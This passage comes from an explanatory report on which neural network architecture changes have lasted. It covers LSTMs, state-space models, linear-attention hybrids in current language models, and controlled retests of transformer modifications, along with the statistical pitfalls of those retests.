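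Much of the delay probably came from a lack of data and computing power, though this can't be tested. The cell changed only modestly. The 1997 version was trained with a shortcut that stopped errors from flowing back beyond the cells. Later users dropped the shortcut but kept the cell, which is good evidence that the architecture itself mattered. Controlled comparisons also support this. In 2014, for instance, Chung and colleagues found that gated units clearly beat ordinary recurrent units of similar size on raw speech.

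The LSTM therefore counts as having lasted. But a forecaster applying the five-year rule in 2002 would have classed it as faded, and would still have had little reason to change that in 2008. Some 2010s designs that now count as faded could also turn out to last, although developers today test promising ideas at scale much sooner than anyone could in 1997.

The transformer began to replace the LSTM in 2017. An LSTM has to process words one at a time, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors far better. The replacement took several years, and Google Translate still used a recurrent network to generate its output in 2020.

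Transformers, which replaced the LSTM, also use part of its design. Highway networks applied the LSTM's gates to very deep networks in 2015. Residual networks then worked well without gates by adding each layer's result to its input, as every transformer layer does. The addition keeps error signals from vanishing across layers, much as the LSTM's cell keeps them from vanishing across time.

### State-space models and Path-X

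By 2021, most work on language had moved to transformers, whose main weakness was long inputs. Doubling the length of an input quadruples the number of comparisons that attention has to make. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, returned to recurrence with a model called S4. Its core is one equation:

new state = A × old state + B × input

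A and B are learned matrices, and a third matrix turns the state into an output. Unlike the LSTM's update, this one is linear and stays the same at every step, so unrolling the equation gives a fixed formula for how much an input from 1, 2 or 1,000 steps ago contributes to the current output. During training, the model can apply this formula to the whole sequence at once. When it generates text, it can use the recurrence instead and store only the current state.

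The choice of the matrix A matters because repeated multiplication by an arbitrary matrix makes old inputs vanish or explode. Earlier work had derived special matrices that preserve a summary of the whole input history. In an earlier state-space model, switching from a random matrix to one of these raised accuracy on a digit-recognition task from 60% to 98%, but that model needed too much memory to be practical. Gu and colleagues found a way to do the same computation up to 30 times faster, with up to 400 times less memory.

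S4 became known for Path-X, the hardest task in the Long Range Arena benchmark. The model reads a 128-by-128 picture one pixel at a time, 16,384 in all, and must decide whether a dashed path connects two dots. Neighbouring parts of the path can be more than 100 steps apart in this sequence. Every earlier model had scored about 50%, the same as guessing. S4 scored 88%, and a later version 96%. Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022) then reached 98.5% with a simpler design in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*.

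S4 was also tested more broadly than most of the designs that faded. Its error on a speech task was half that of specialised networks, and it generated text 60 times faster than a standard transformer. But it was still slightly worse than transformers at predicting text.

Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, showed that the Long Range Arena had greatly exaggerated S4's advantage. Models on this benchmark usually learned each task from a random starting point, whereas transformers in practical use go through pretraining first. Amos and colleagues therefore pretrained transformers on the benchmark's own training data, by hiding parts of each sequence and having the model fill them in. This required no extra data. The scores are in per cent:

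| Model | Average over six tasks | Path-X |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer in the original benchmark | 53.7 | Chance |
| Larger transformer with a newer way of marking positions | 74.3 | 84.7 |
| The same transformer, pretrained | 86.2 | 93.0 |
| S4 | 86.1 | 96.4 |
| S4, pretrained | 86.8 | 96.9 |

A larger, more modern transformer closed about 20 points of the original 32-point gap before any pretraining, and pretraining closed the rest. That transformer also scored 84.7% on Path-X, a task transformers were thought unable to learn. The gains from pretraining remained when Amos and colleagues gave the pretrained and non-pretrained versions of a model the same total compute.

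They also found that pretraining made most of S4's structure unnecessary, since a much simpler linear recurrence did about as well. But S4 still handled long sequences better than the transformer. On a version of Path-X with 65,536 pixels, the transformer was too computationally demanding to run, while a pretrained S4 scored 87%. So the benchmark was a poor guide to which architecture was more capable, but it correctly pointed to S4's advantage on long sequences, which later led to the use of state-space layers in large models.

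### From S4 to Mamba

S4 treats every input alike, which is a handicap for language. A reader can skip a filler word and hold on to a name, but a model whose A and B never change can't make that choice. In December 2023, Gu and Dao introduced Mamba, which calculates parts of the update from the input itself:

new state = A(input) × old state + B(input) × input

Mamba can store one word and nearly ignore the next, somewhat as an LSTM does with its gates. This meant the fixed formula no longer worked, because an old word's contribution depended on every word since. Gu and Dao wrote software for graphics processors that still calculated the recurrence quickly. They reported that a Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size on language tests.

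A second line of work reached a similar place from attention. Linear attention replaces the transformer's growing store of keys and values with a single table of fixed size, and Dao and Gu showed in 2024 that this is mathematically very close to a state-space model. Gated DeltaNet, now the most common version in Alibaba's Qwen models, combines Mamba-style forgetting with a rule for correcting old entries. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes the update:

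faded memory = a × old memory

new memory = faded memory + b × key × (new value − value found under that key)

The model calculates a and b, both between 0 and 1, from the current word. If a story places John in the garden and later in the kitchen, a table that only adds entries would return a blend of both places for John. Gated DeltaNet first looks up what it has stored for John, then adds the difference between that and the new entry, so "kitchen" largely replaces "garden".

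Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gives each row of the table its own rate of forgetting. If all the rates are equal, it is the same as Gated DeltaNet, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention improved mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points in tests on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters.

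### Mixed designs in current models

A table of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text, so developers usually keep some attention layers that can look up any earlier word. These are some of the open models that use such mixtures, with MiniMax's three generations for comparison. Sparse attention compares each word with only a selection of the earlier ones.

| Developer | Models | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
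|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 | Mamba-2 | A few, full |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next to Qwen3.8 | Gated DeltaNet, 3 in 4 | 1 in 4, full or sparse |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Kimi Delta Attention, 69 of 93 | 24, full |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi Delta Attention, 69 of 93 | 24, sparse |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3-Flash | Kimi Delta Attention, 34 of 45 | 11, sparse |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-01 and M1 | Lightning Attention, 7 in 8 | 1 in 8, full |
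| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2 | None | All, full |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | None | 3 full, 57 sparse |

These are large models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Small models use mixtures too. In November 2026, the non-profit institute Ai2 released five hybrids with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as tools for studying how models learn.

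The main motive is efficiency. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), a Mamba-2 layer stores a fixed amount of data as the model writes, whereas an attention layer stores more with every word. Mamba-2 layers therefore let the model produce long answers faster. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* likewise describes most of K3's new components as efficiency measures. K3.1 Pro goes further than K3 by letting each word in its 24 attention layers attend to at most 2,048 earlier positions.

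How common are these designs? Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, list 58 model releases with known attention designs. They classify 17 of the 27 from 2026 as hybrids, but this includes models that only mix full attention with attention to nearby words. Counting just the releases with state-space or linear-attention layers gives a lower share:

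| Period | Releases | With state-space or linear-attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 6 |
| January to September 2026 | 27 | 9 |

Six of the nine in 2026 are Qwen models, so much of the rise comes from one developer. Tan and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, and they chose the list by hand. Their comparison of 11 top open models depends less on their choices because it starts from an outside ranking. Five of the 11 have linear-attention layers, and all 11 can still look up individual earlier words.

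### Do the mixtures reason as well?

The best direct evidence for mixtures comes from Alibaba's own tests, in which its Qwen team trained three 25-billion-parameter models on 480 billion tokens. The model with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9% over nine benchmarks. A mixture with Gated DeltaNet averaged 53.8% and did better on eight of them. The third model, in which three quarters of the layers could attend only to the last 128 tokens, averaged 51.2%.

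That third result is a reason for some caution, because the model came out ahead on average even though those layers have access to strictly less of the input than full attention does. Part of Gated DeltaNet's gain may have come from how the models were trained, or from chance, since the comparison used only one model of each type. Moonshot's paper *Kimi Linear* also reports that its mixture beat full attention in training runs of 1.4 trillion tokens.

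MiniMax reached the opposite conclusion and went back to full attention in every layer. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the company's earlier mixture of linear and full attention seemed to match full attention on standard benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and the reasoning collection BBH, but was clearly worse at complex multi-step reasoning at a larger scale. Linear attention was also sensitive to low-precision storage, and it lacked built-in software support for saving money by reusing the work done on opening text that many requests share.

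MMLU, MATH and BBH are also among the nine benchmarks in Alibaba's comparison, so those scores can't resolve MiniMax's objection. MiniMax gave no figures for the loss in reasoning and published numbers only for a different mixture, in which some layers process only nearby words. One such model kept its MMLU score but fell from 90% to 72% on a test of finding common words in a 128,000-token text.

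MiniMax's worry has some theoretical support. Answering a question such as "Where does Anna's sister work?" takes two lookups, the second depending on the result of the first. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that a block with one attention layer and any number of recurrent layers needs a capacity that grows at least as fast as the square root of the problem's size to handle chained lookups like this. Real models stack many of these blocks, so the theorem doesn't show that they must fail. As a fix, the paper proposes letting the attention layers read from the same store several times.

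MiniMax's mixture also differed from Alibaba's. It used attention in one layer out of eight rather than one in four, and its Lightning Attention doesn't correct old entries as Gated DeltaNet does. The success of Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8 model suggests that newer mixtures can work at very large scale, but it doesn't show that they reason better than full attention would have, because these models also had new training recipes and data. On its product site, Moonshot credits all of these changes together with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor (Kimi, 2026).

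Removing attention altogether still reduces performance. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Mamba-style model without attention to imitate a transformer with a billion parameters. The model predicted text almost as well as the transformer but did worse on some tasks.

State-space models have partly lasted. Nvidia's models use Mamba-2 itself, and several of the best open models use close relatives, always alongside attention. The earliest of these releases date from 2025, so the design cannot have been a standard component for three years before 2028. Results on Path-X hinted that the design was useful for long inputs, but the developers who adopted such layers cite speed, memory and language scores as their reasons.

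### Lasting changes that began elsewhere

The most important components of current language models never had a surprising debut on a reasoning benchmark. Their first tests were mostly in translation or text prediction:

| Change | First evidence | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, 2014 | English-to-French translation: 26.8 BLEU points, against 17.8 without it | Some form in all 11 of Tan and colleagues' top open models |
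| Transformer, 2017 | English-to-German translation: 28.4 points, over 2 more than the best earlier system | The basis of most leading language models |
| Mixture-of-experts layers, 2017 | Text prediction and translation with far more parameters at similar compute | 10 of the 11 |
| RMSNorm, 2019 | Similar quality to the usual method, with 7% to 64% less running time | Standard in many open models, including Qwen3.8 |
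| SwiGLU, 2020 | Lower error in text prediction with equal parameters and compute | Common since Meta's LLaMA in 2023, with notable exceptions |

(BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, on a scale of 0 to 100.)

Translation systems in 2014 compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it, and quality fell sharply on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention to solve this problem. It let the system use every word of the original as it wrote each word of the translation. The large gain was in translation itself, the task that developers of these systems cared about, and within two years Google was using attention in production.

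The transformer kept attention and removed the recurrent network around it. Vaswani and colleagues reported better translations with a fraction of the training compute used by earlier models. They also tried the model on sentence parsing, but the paper included nothing like a reasoning test. However much the transformer contributed to later progress, its adoption didn't depend on an artificial benchmark.

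A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large block of a network with many smaller ones, called experts. A small router picks a few of them for each token:

output = sum of (router weight × expert's output), over the chosen experts

Mixtures of experts date from 1991, but the modern version comes from Shazeer and colleagues, who placed mixture-of-experts layers between LSTM layers in 2017. These layers add parameters for storing knowledge while barely changing the computation per token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. In MiniMax's tests, splitting 32 experts into 128 smaller ones raised the score on MATH from 19.6% to 24.1% with the same number of parameters. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) credits such layers with better accuracy for a fraction of the active parameters. Like the LSTM, mixtures of experts took a long time to become widely used. Few well-known open models used them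 until Mistral released Mixtral in late 2023.

RMSNorm and SwiGLU are much smaller changes. Networks rescale their internal numbers between layers to keep training stable. The usual method subtracts the average and then divides by the spread. Zhang and Sennrich dropped the subtraction:

output = learned scale × input ÷ √(average of the squared inputs)

SwiGLU changes the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. It calculates two versions of the input and multiplies them, so one acts as a gate on the other. In a 2020 test at equal size and compute, Shazeer found that SwiGLU had an average prediction error of 1.636, compared with 1.677 for the ordinary version. He offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". The Universal Reasoning Model depends on the same kind of gated activation.

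SwiGLU is less firmly established than RMSNorm. Nemotron 3 Nano uses a simpler function, the squared ReLU, in its expert layers, and Kimi K3 uses a new one called SiTU. Evidently, developers can replace a standard component even when no one has shown that it never worked.

### What the successes have in common

Four features often suggested as early signs of a lasting design each look less useful when the designs that lasted are compared with those that faded. These features are success on a broad range of tasks, a good fit with available hardware, gains that grow with model size, and ease of adding the design to existing networks.

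The Universal Transformer faded even though its early successes ranged from artificial puzzles to translation, a wider range than the LSTM had in 1997. Success on varied tasks makes it less likely that a score comes from a flaw in one benchmark, as happened with RAVEN, but it is little evidence that developers will find the design worth its cost.

The transformer replaced the LSTM partly because it fit the hardware better, and MiniMax's retreat shows how much the surrounding software can matter. The Relation Network also fit the hardware well, because a graphics processor can run its comparisons in parallel. Mamba needed custom software from the beginning. Software can also improve a design's fit after its release. The Qwen team, for example, has written a version of Gated DeltaNet whose forward pass runs two to three times as fast as the standard one.

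The Relation Network is the best evidence that a component can be easy to insert and still not last. Santoro and colleagues presented it as a module that others could plug into their own networks, and this proved easy to do, but developers had little reason to keep it once FiLM did better on CLEVR without comparing pairs of objects. The transformer, the most successful design, required developers to replace the whole network. Easy insertion probably speeds up adoption of a component that already works, as with RMSNorm and SwiGLU.

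Gains that grow with size are harder to check, because the papers that introduced the faded designs didn't measure their advantage across a wide range of sizes. The nearest test is Primer, which So and colleagues at Google found through an automated search in 2021. Its two main changes to the transformer were a squared ReLU and a short convolution applied to the queries, keys and values. The team reported that Primer's advantage increased with compute, and that a 1.9-billion-parameter version needed a third of the transformer's training compute to perform equally well on new tasks.

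Primer lasted only in part, at best. It never became standard as a complete design, but parts of it appear in later models. Nemotron 3 Nano uses the squared ReLU, and Qwen3.8's Gated DeltaNet layers apply short convolutions to the queries, keys and values, as Primer does.

Efficiency is a somewhat better guide to which results lasted. RMSNorm saved time, SwiGLU added no computation, and the transformer took less computation to train than its rivals. State-space layers save memory on long texts. By contrast, the Universal Transformer saved parameters but not computation, and the DNC was slow to train. But efficiency alone would not have been enough to forecast the outcome. In late 2021, Primer promised a large saving on language modelling and was easy to add to a transformer, while S4 still trailed transformers at predicting text. A forecaster would have had good reason to expect Primer to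 last, yet S4's descendants now make up most of the layers in Kimi K3.

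## How often do architecture changes help when they are retested?

The two main retests of changes to transformers, from 2021 and 2026, suggest that only about one published change in ten brings a clear improvement without requiring more resources. In a retest, one team builds many published changes into the same model, trains every version on the same data and compares the results. This gives a better estimate of how often new designs succeed than case histories do, because people mainly remember the triumphs and the disappointments.

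### Fifty-one versions of one transformer

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) asked why developers had adopted so few of the proposed changes to the transformer. They tested more than 40 changes to a standard model with 223 million parameters, or 51 versions if different settings of one change count separately. They trained each version on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained fresh copies to translate English into German. They kept the training settings almost the same throughout, and with a few exceptions, each version matched the standard model in either parameters or computation.

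Their main measure was loss, the average error in predicting hidden text:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

Lower is better, and a perfect model would have a loss of 0. These are some of the results:

| Version | Final loss | Training steps per second | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 1.838 | 3.50 | 223 million |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 3.53 | 223 million |
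| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 3.68 | 223 million |
| Mixture of experts | 1.785 | 3.20 | 648 million |
| Mixture of softmaxes (blends several output predictions) | 1.821 | 2.24 | 232 million |
| Product key memory (adds a large lookup table) | 1.798 | 0.25 | 421 million |
| Evolved Transformer (found by automated search) | 1.863 | 3.09 | 217 million |
| Universal Transformer | 2.053 | 0.88 | 84 million |

Fifteen of the 51 versions ended with a lower loss than the standard transformer. Eleven beat it by more than 0.01, which is twice the spread between runs that the team measured early in the standard model's training. Only six of those eleven needed no extra parameters and ran at least as fast. Those six are 12% of the versions, but they represent only two ideas. One version uses RMSNorm, and the other five use gated activations, including SwiGLU.

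Narang and colleagues sorted the changes that helped into three groups: minor adjustments, changes that made the model larger or slower, and ideas that came from the same software they used for the retest. Mixture-of-experts layers belong to both the second and third groups. A change may work best in the code its inventors adjusted it for, which would make its gain hard for other teams to reproduce. Coding errors are a less likely explanation for the failures, because the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its versions, and all six who replied confirmed that they were correct.

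The test was good at identifying changes that developers later used. SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixture-of-experts layers all passed it and became common. Mixture of softmaxes and product key memories also passed, but they were slow and never became standard. This record is a little less impressive than it looks, because the test and the later adoption were not independent. Noam Shazeer, who proposed SwiGLU and the modern mixture-of-experts layer, co-wrote the study, and a good result in a well-known retest may have encouraged developers to try a change.

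### Nineteen newer changes

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the 2021 study with newer changes and larger models. They tested 19 changes (the paper counts 20 methods because it includes the unmodified baseline). Each model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on the same 23 billion tokens in the same order. The baseline already contained SwiGLU and RMSNorm, two changes that had done well in the 2021 study, so a new change had to improve on them.

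The team judged the models by their average score on 12 tasks, including questions about science, common sense and short texts. To find out how much this average varies by chance, it trained the baseline three times with different seeds. The scores were 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, with a mean of 48.29% and a standard deviation of 0.21 points. This is the noise floor. Each change then gets a z-score:

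z = (score with the change − 48.29) ÷ 0.21

If a change has no effect, its z-score should fall outside the range from −2 to 2 only about 5% of the time. But if none of 19 changes has an effect, there is still a 62% chance that at least one will fall outside that range. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. This lowers the rate for each change from 5% to 0.26% and raises the required z-score from about 2 to about 3, in either direction.

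| Change | What it alters | Difference in points | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Ignores words with below-average attention | +0.9 | 4.5 |
| HybridNorm | Where the network rescales its numbers | +0.7 | 3.2 |
| QK-Norm | Rescales queries and keys | +0.5 | 2.5 |
| Squared ReLU | The function inside the feed-forward layers | +0.5 | 2.4 |
| HyperConnections | How layers connect | −2.0 | −9.8 |
| Attention Residuals | How layers connect | −6.1 | −29.5 |
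| SSMax | How sharply attention focuses | −6.2 | −29.9 |
| Sigmoid attention | Replaces the softmax in attention | −16.1 | −77.7 |

Two of the 19 changes, Softpick and HybridNorm, were clearly better than the baseline. Five were clearly worse, and the other 12 showed no clear difference.

Zhao and colleagues then tried 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts, each time within the first 3,500 of 44,000 training steps. Softpick trained normally and stayed about one point ahead. So only one of the 19 changes passed at both sizes.

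Two clear winners may be too high a count. The z-scores treat the standard deviation of 0.21 as exact, although it comes from only three runs. The team also trained Softpick three times, and comparing those runs with the three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, or 0.10 when multiplied by 19, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. HybridNorm had only one run at the smaller size. Softpick's gain is still probably real, since it did better on 11 of the 12 tasks and kept its lead in the larger model.

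The results at 3 billion parameters are more encouraging for the changes that narrowly missed. All seven promising changes that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But they share a single baseline run, and if that run scored low by chance, all seven look better than they are. The ranking also changed, with Softpick falling from first to sixth and a combination of QK-Norm and another gated activation, previously within the noise, coming first.

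### How a small rise in loss can hide a large failure

Sigmoid attention raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered task scores by 16 points, and SSMax raised the loss by 3.0% and lowered task scores by 6 points. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are fairly easy to guess from the words just before them, so a model can lose an important ability with little change in loss if few tokens depend on that ability.

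In an invented example, one token in 50 is a name that the model can predict only by finding it earlier in the text. A good model gives the right name a probability of 50%, and a damaged one gives it 3%. The loss on that token rises by ln(0.50 ÷ 0.03), or 2.8, but the average loss rises by only 0.056, almost exactly the increase that sigmoid attention caused. On a test of only such names, the damaged model would fail almost every time.

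Something similar seems to have happened on LAMBADA, where a model has to predict a passage's last word. The baseline scored 42% and sigmoid attention scored close to zero. In ordinary attention, a single word can take nearly all of the weight. Zhao and colleagues' sigmoid version weighs each word separately:

weight = sigmoid(score) ÷ length of the text

The formula divides each sigmoid, which never exceeds 1, by the number of tokens, so in a text of 1,024 tokens no token can have a weight above 1/1,024. When the model looks up a name, the signal is therefore about a thousand times weaker than it could be under softmax, unless the network learns to amplify it. This problem may come from the particular formula rather than from sigmoid attention in general.

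But this explanation is incomplete. The paper describes drops of 3 to 8 points on the other 11 tasks. Together with the drop on LAMBADA, these would lower the average by at most 11 points, not 16. For SSMax, the paper describes drops of about 2 points on nearly every task, which can't produce an average drop of 6 points.

Ranking the designs by loss would have placed both changes below the baseline but given little idea of how bad they were. Sigmoid attention increased loss by about four times the 0.015 change that the team saw when it retrained the baseline on different hardware. Similarly, in the 2021 study, a design named transparent attention had a loss only 2% above the standard transformer's but scored 54.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with the transformer's 71.7.

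### Which design wins depends on size

A retest at one size can also mislead. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained over 100 models from ten architecture families, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. These are the SuperGLUE scores of five of them:

| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 56.9 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
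| Evolved Transformer | 57.1 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 57.9 | 67.1 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 81.4 |
| Gated activation | 57.0 | 67.4 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 82.9 |
| Switch Transformer (mixture of experts) | 63.8 | 68.0 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 75.2 |

The standard transformer grew from 16 million parameters at the tiny size to 2.9 billion at XL. All four alternatives beat it at the tiny size. At XL, only the gated activation did, while the mixture of softmaxes scored about as well as the standard transformer. Some of the differences must be noise, since the gated model's score barely changed from base to large and then jumped by more than 8 points. The general trend is clearer in the loss, which fell fastest with added computation in the standard transformer. Many of the designs that did well at small sizes improved less as they were scaled up.

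A lower loss again did not guarantee better task scores. The large Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, had a lower loss than the base-size standard transformer (1.69 against 1.75) but scored 7 points lower on SuperGLUE.

Tay and colleagues advised caution before spending heavily on designs that drastically change attention. Results for Performer, an early form of linear attention, supported this: its loss fell only from 2.23 to 2.16 between the base and large sizes, while the standard transformer's fell from 1.75 to 1.61. However, other forms of linear attention have proved useful in the mixed designs of current models.

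### Would tuning have rescued the losers?

Both main studies tested every change with nearly the same training settings, which developers had worked out on standard transformers. This puts new designs at a disadvantage because they might need different settings, such as a different learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the parameters.

Narang and colleagues checked this objection on the Universal Transformer. After an eighth of the normal training, its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the standard transformer. Of the 25 other configurations they tried, only two did better than the first. The better of the two reached 2.265, closing about 60% of the gap. That configuration was slightly larger and cut the number of repetitions from 16 to 2, which removed most of the recurrence that distinguishes the Universal Transformer from the standard one.

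Two earlier studies of the LSTM tuned every version separately. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard LSTM with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music. They tried 200 random sets of training settings for each combination of version and task, for a total of 5,400 runs and almost 15 years of processor time. They compared the best tenth of the runs and corrected for multiple tests.

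None of the eight variants was significantly better than the standard LSTM. Removing the forget gate made it significantly worse on all three tasks, while two simplifications did no significant harm. Most of the variants removed a part instead of adding a new idea, so this result doesn't measure how often new proposals succeed. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented the LSTM, was a co-author of the study. The learning rate alone accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in test results, so a badly chosen one could easily hide an architectural gain or create the appearance of one.

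Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retested two real challengers. One was the Recurrent Highway Network and the other, known as NAS, came from an automated search over thousands of candidate designs. Both had beaten published LSTMs at predicting text. Melis and colleagues let an automatic tuner choose the settings for all three designs, which took thousands of trials. Perplexity is a form of loss that roughly measures how many equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better:

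| Design (24 to 28 million parameters) | Penn Treebank, published | Penn Treebank, retuned | WikiText-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The tuning reversed the models' ranking. The LSTM improved most, probably because the newer designs' inventors had already tuned them carefully. Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of 1.0 was enough to rule out chance, and the LSTM led by more than that on both datasets. On a third dataset, it roughly tied with the Recurrent Highway Network, though the team trained all the models there for much less time than usual.

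Careful tuning can therefore help a neglected baseline more than it helps the new design. Given the LSTM studies, fixed settings probably don't explain most of the failures in the transformer studies, but they could still explain why any particular change failed.

### Good changes that fail a retest

QK-Norm missed Zhao and colleagues' strict threshold, although Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and other models use it. It rescales queries and keys before attention compares them, which keeps the comparison scores from growing too large. Its main benefit is more stable training, which can't be measured by the final score of a run that finished normally. Squared ReLU, also in current use, missed the threshold too.

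The threshold makes such misses likely. A change had to gain about 0.63 points to pass, and a single run of a change that truly adds half a point will fall short about three times in four. The correction reduces false positives, but it also causes many small, real gains to be missed.

A transformer layer normally adds its output to a single running state. HyperConnections, which Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Hyper-Connections*, keeps several copies of that state and lets the network learn how to mix them before and after each layer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that HyperConnections failed because it may need a very large model, and they attribute the original gains to one with 671 billion parameters. But Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance tested models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. At 1 billion, four copies lowered the loss from 2.811 to 2.781 and raised the average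 task score from 62.5% to 63.8%.

Size therefore can't explain the different results, but the implementation might. Zhao and colleagues tested a cut-down version with two copies and no learned mixing at the layer's input. When Zhu and colleagues kept the network from learning its mixing weights, the loss rose by 0.021, about two thirds of the design's total gain. Zhu and colleagues also trained their models on 500 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as in the retest. Zhao and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about the published design.

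Moonshot's Attention Residuals let each layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers:

input to layer = sum of (weight i × output of earlier layer i)

weights = softmax(learned query · rescaled output i)

In the retest, Moonshot's Attention Residuals design lowered the average score by 6.1 points at 1.2 billion parameters and 6.7 points at 3 billion. In Moonshot's own test, scores rose on all nine benchmarks, by 2.7 points on average, according to CodeKK's *Attention Residuals*, a copy of the company's project page. That test used a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The largest gain, from 36.9% to 44.4%, was on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with only 198 questions, so luck may have contributed to it.

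Zhao and colleagues' formula divides the scores inside the softmax by about 45, the square root of the model's width. Moonshot's published code doesn't do this, nor does the formula in *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), which proposes a modified design, although Zhao and colleagues write that they checked their version against the original line by line. With scores 45 times smaller, the weights stay nearly equal unless the learned query grows very large, so each layer receives close to a plain average of everything before it. This could explain much of the failure, but only a rerun without the division would settle it.

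At least two large models already use the design, in a form that saves memory by grouping layers into blocks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes one, which has four layers to a block. The other is Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In Moonshot's own experiments, the block version matched a standard model while using 20% less training compute. The design failed badly in a retest but is now part of one of the strongest open models, though it is too recent to count as a lasting advance.

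Mixture-of-experts layers, which most of the top open models now use, are the most important example of a successful design that did poorly in a retest. In Tay and colleagues' study, the loss of the Switch Transformer, which uses these layers, fell more slowly with added computation than that of almost any other design. The team warned that they had scaled the largest version poorly, and a reader who ignored that warning would have wrongly dismissed the design.

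### What the success rate measures

Zhao and colleagues found two clear successes among 19 changes, a rate of 11%. Even if the 19 were a random sample of published changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 33%. But the team chose them by hand and required at least one published test on a model with 500 million parameters or more. Designs tested only in small puzzle solvers would not have qualified, and their success rate could well be lower.

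The team also left out state-space models and linear attention, the newer designs with the best record of adoption. Some of the 19 had little chance to help. Softmax-Cap limits attention scores that rise above 50, which almost never happened in the short texts of the retest. SSMax is meant for long texts, but the training texts were at most 1,024 tokens long.

The 11% is the share of changes that survived a retest, not the share that developers went on to use for years. Mixture of softmaxes survived its 2021 retest, but its gain was not worth the lost speed. QK-Norm failed its 2026 retest, yet developers value it for keeping large training runs stable. Softpick, the one change that passed at both sizes, dates from 2025, so it could not count as lasting before 2028.

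## Why do early results shrink, and why are some good ideas missed?

Most gains that researchers have retested shrank or disappeared. The usual causes are a weak baseline, uncounted computation, noise in small tests, picking the best of many attempts, and fitting a system to one benchmark. A careful reader can check for each. But tests also miss good designs, particularly ones that need a larger model or different hardware.

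### Weak baselines

A team may spend months tuning its new design but copy the standard model's settings from an old paper. The best measurement of how much this matters comes from research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Many papers had reported that a new optimizer trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) retested ten of these alternatives and tuned each one separately.

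Much of the speedup claimed for alternatives to the AdamW optimizer came from running AdamW at a poor learning rate. Several papers had taken that rate from the recipe for OpenAI's GPT-3, and changing it alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage fell to about 1.1 times.

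Comparing two methods under identical settings can be unfair because each may need different settings to perform well. The optimizer Lion, for example, worked best with a weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) of about 0.6, while AdamW needed about 0.1. Rankings also changed late in training, so comparing unfinished runs could lead researchers to choose the worse method.

Melis and colleagues' retest of the LSTM showed that tuning can reverse a ranking of architectures, as it can with optimizers. To judge a new result, a reader can check how many settings the team tried for each model, and whether other teams got similar scores from the same baseline.

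### Uncounted computation

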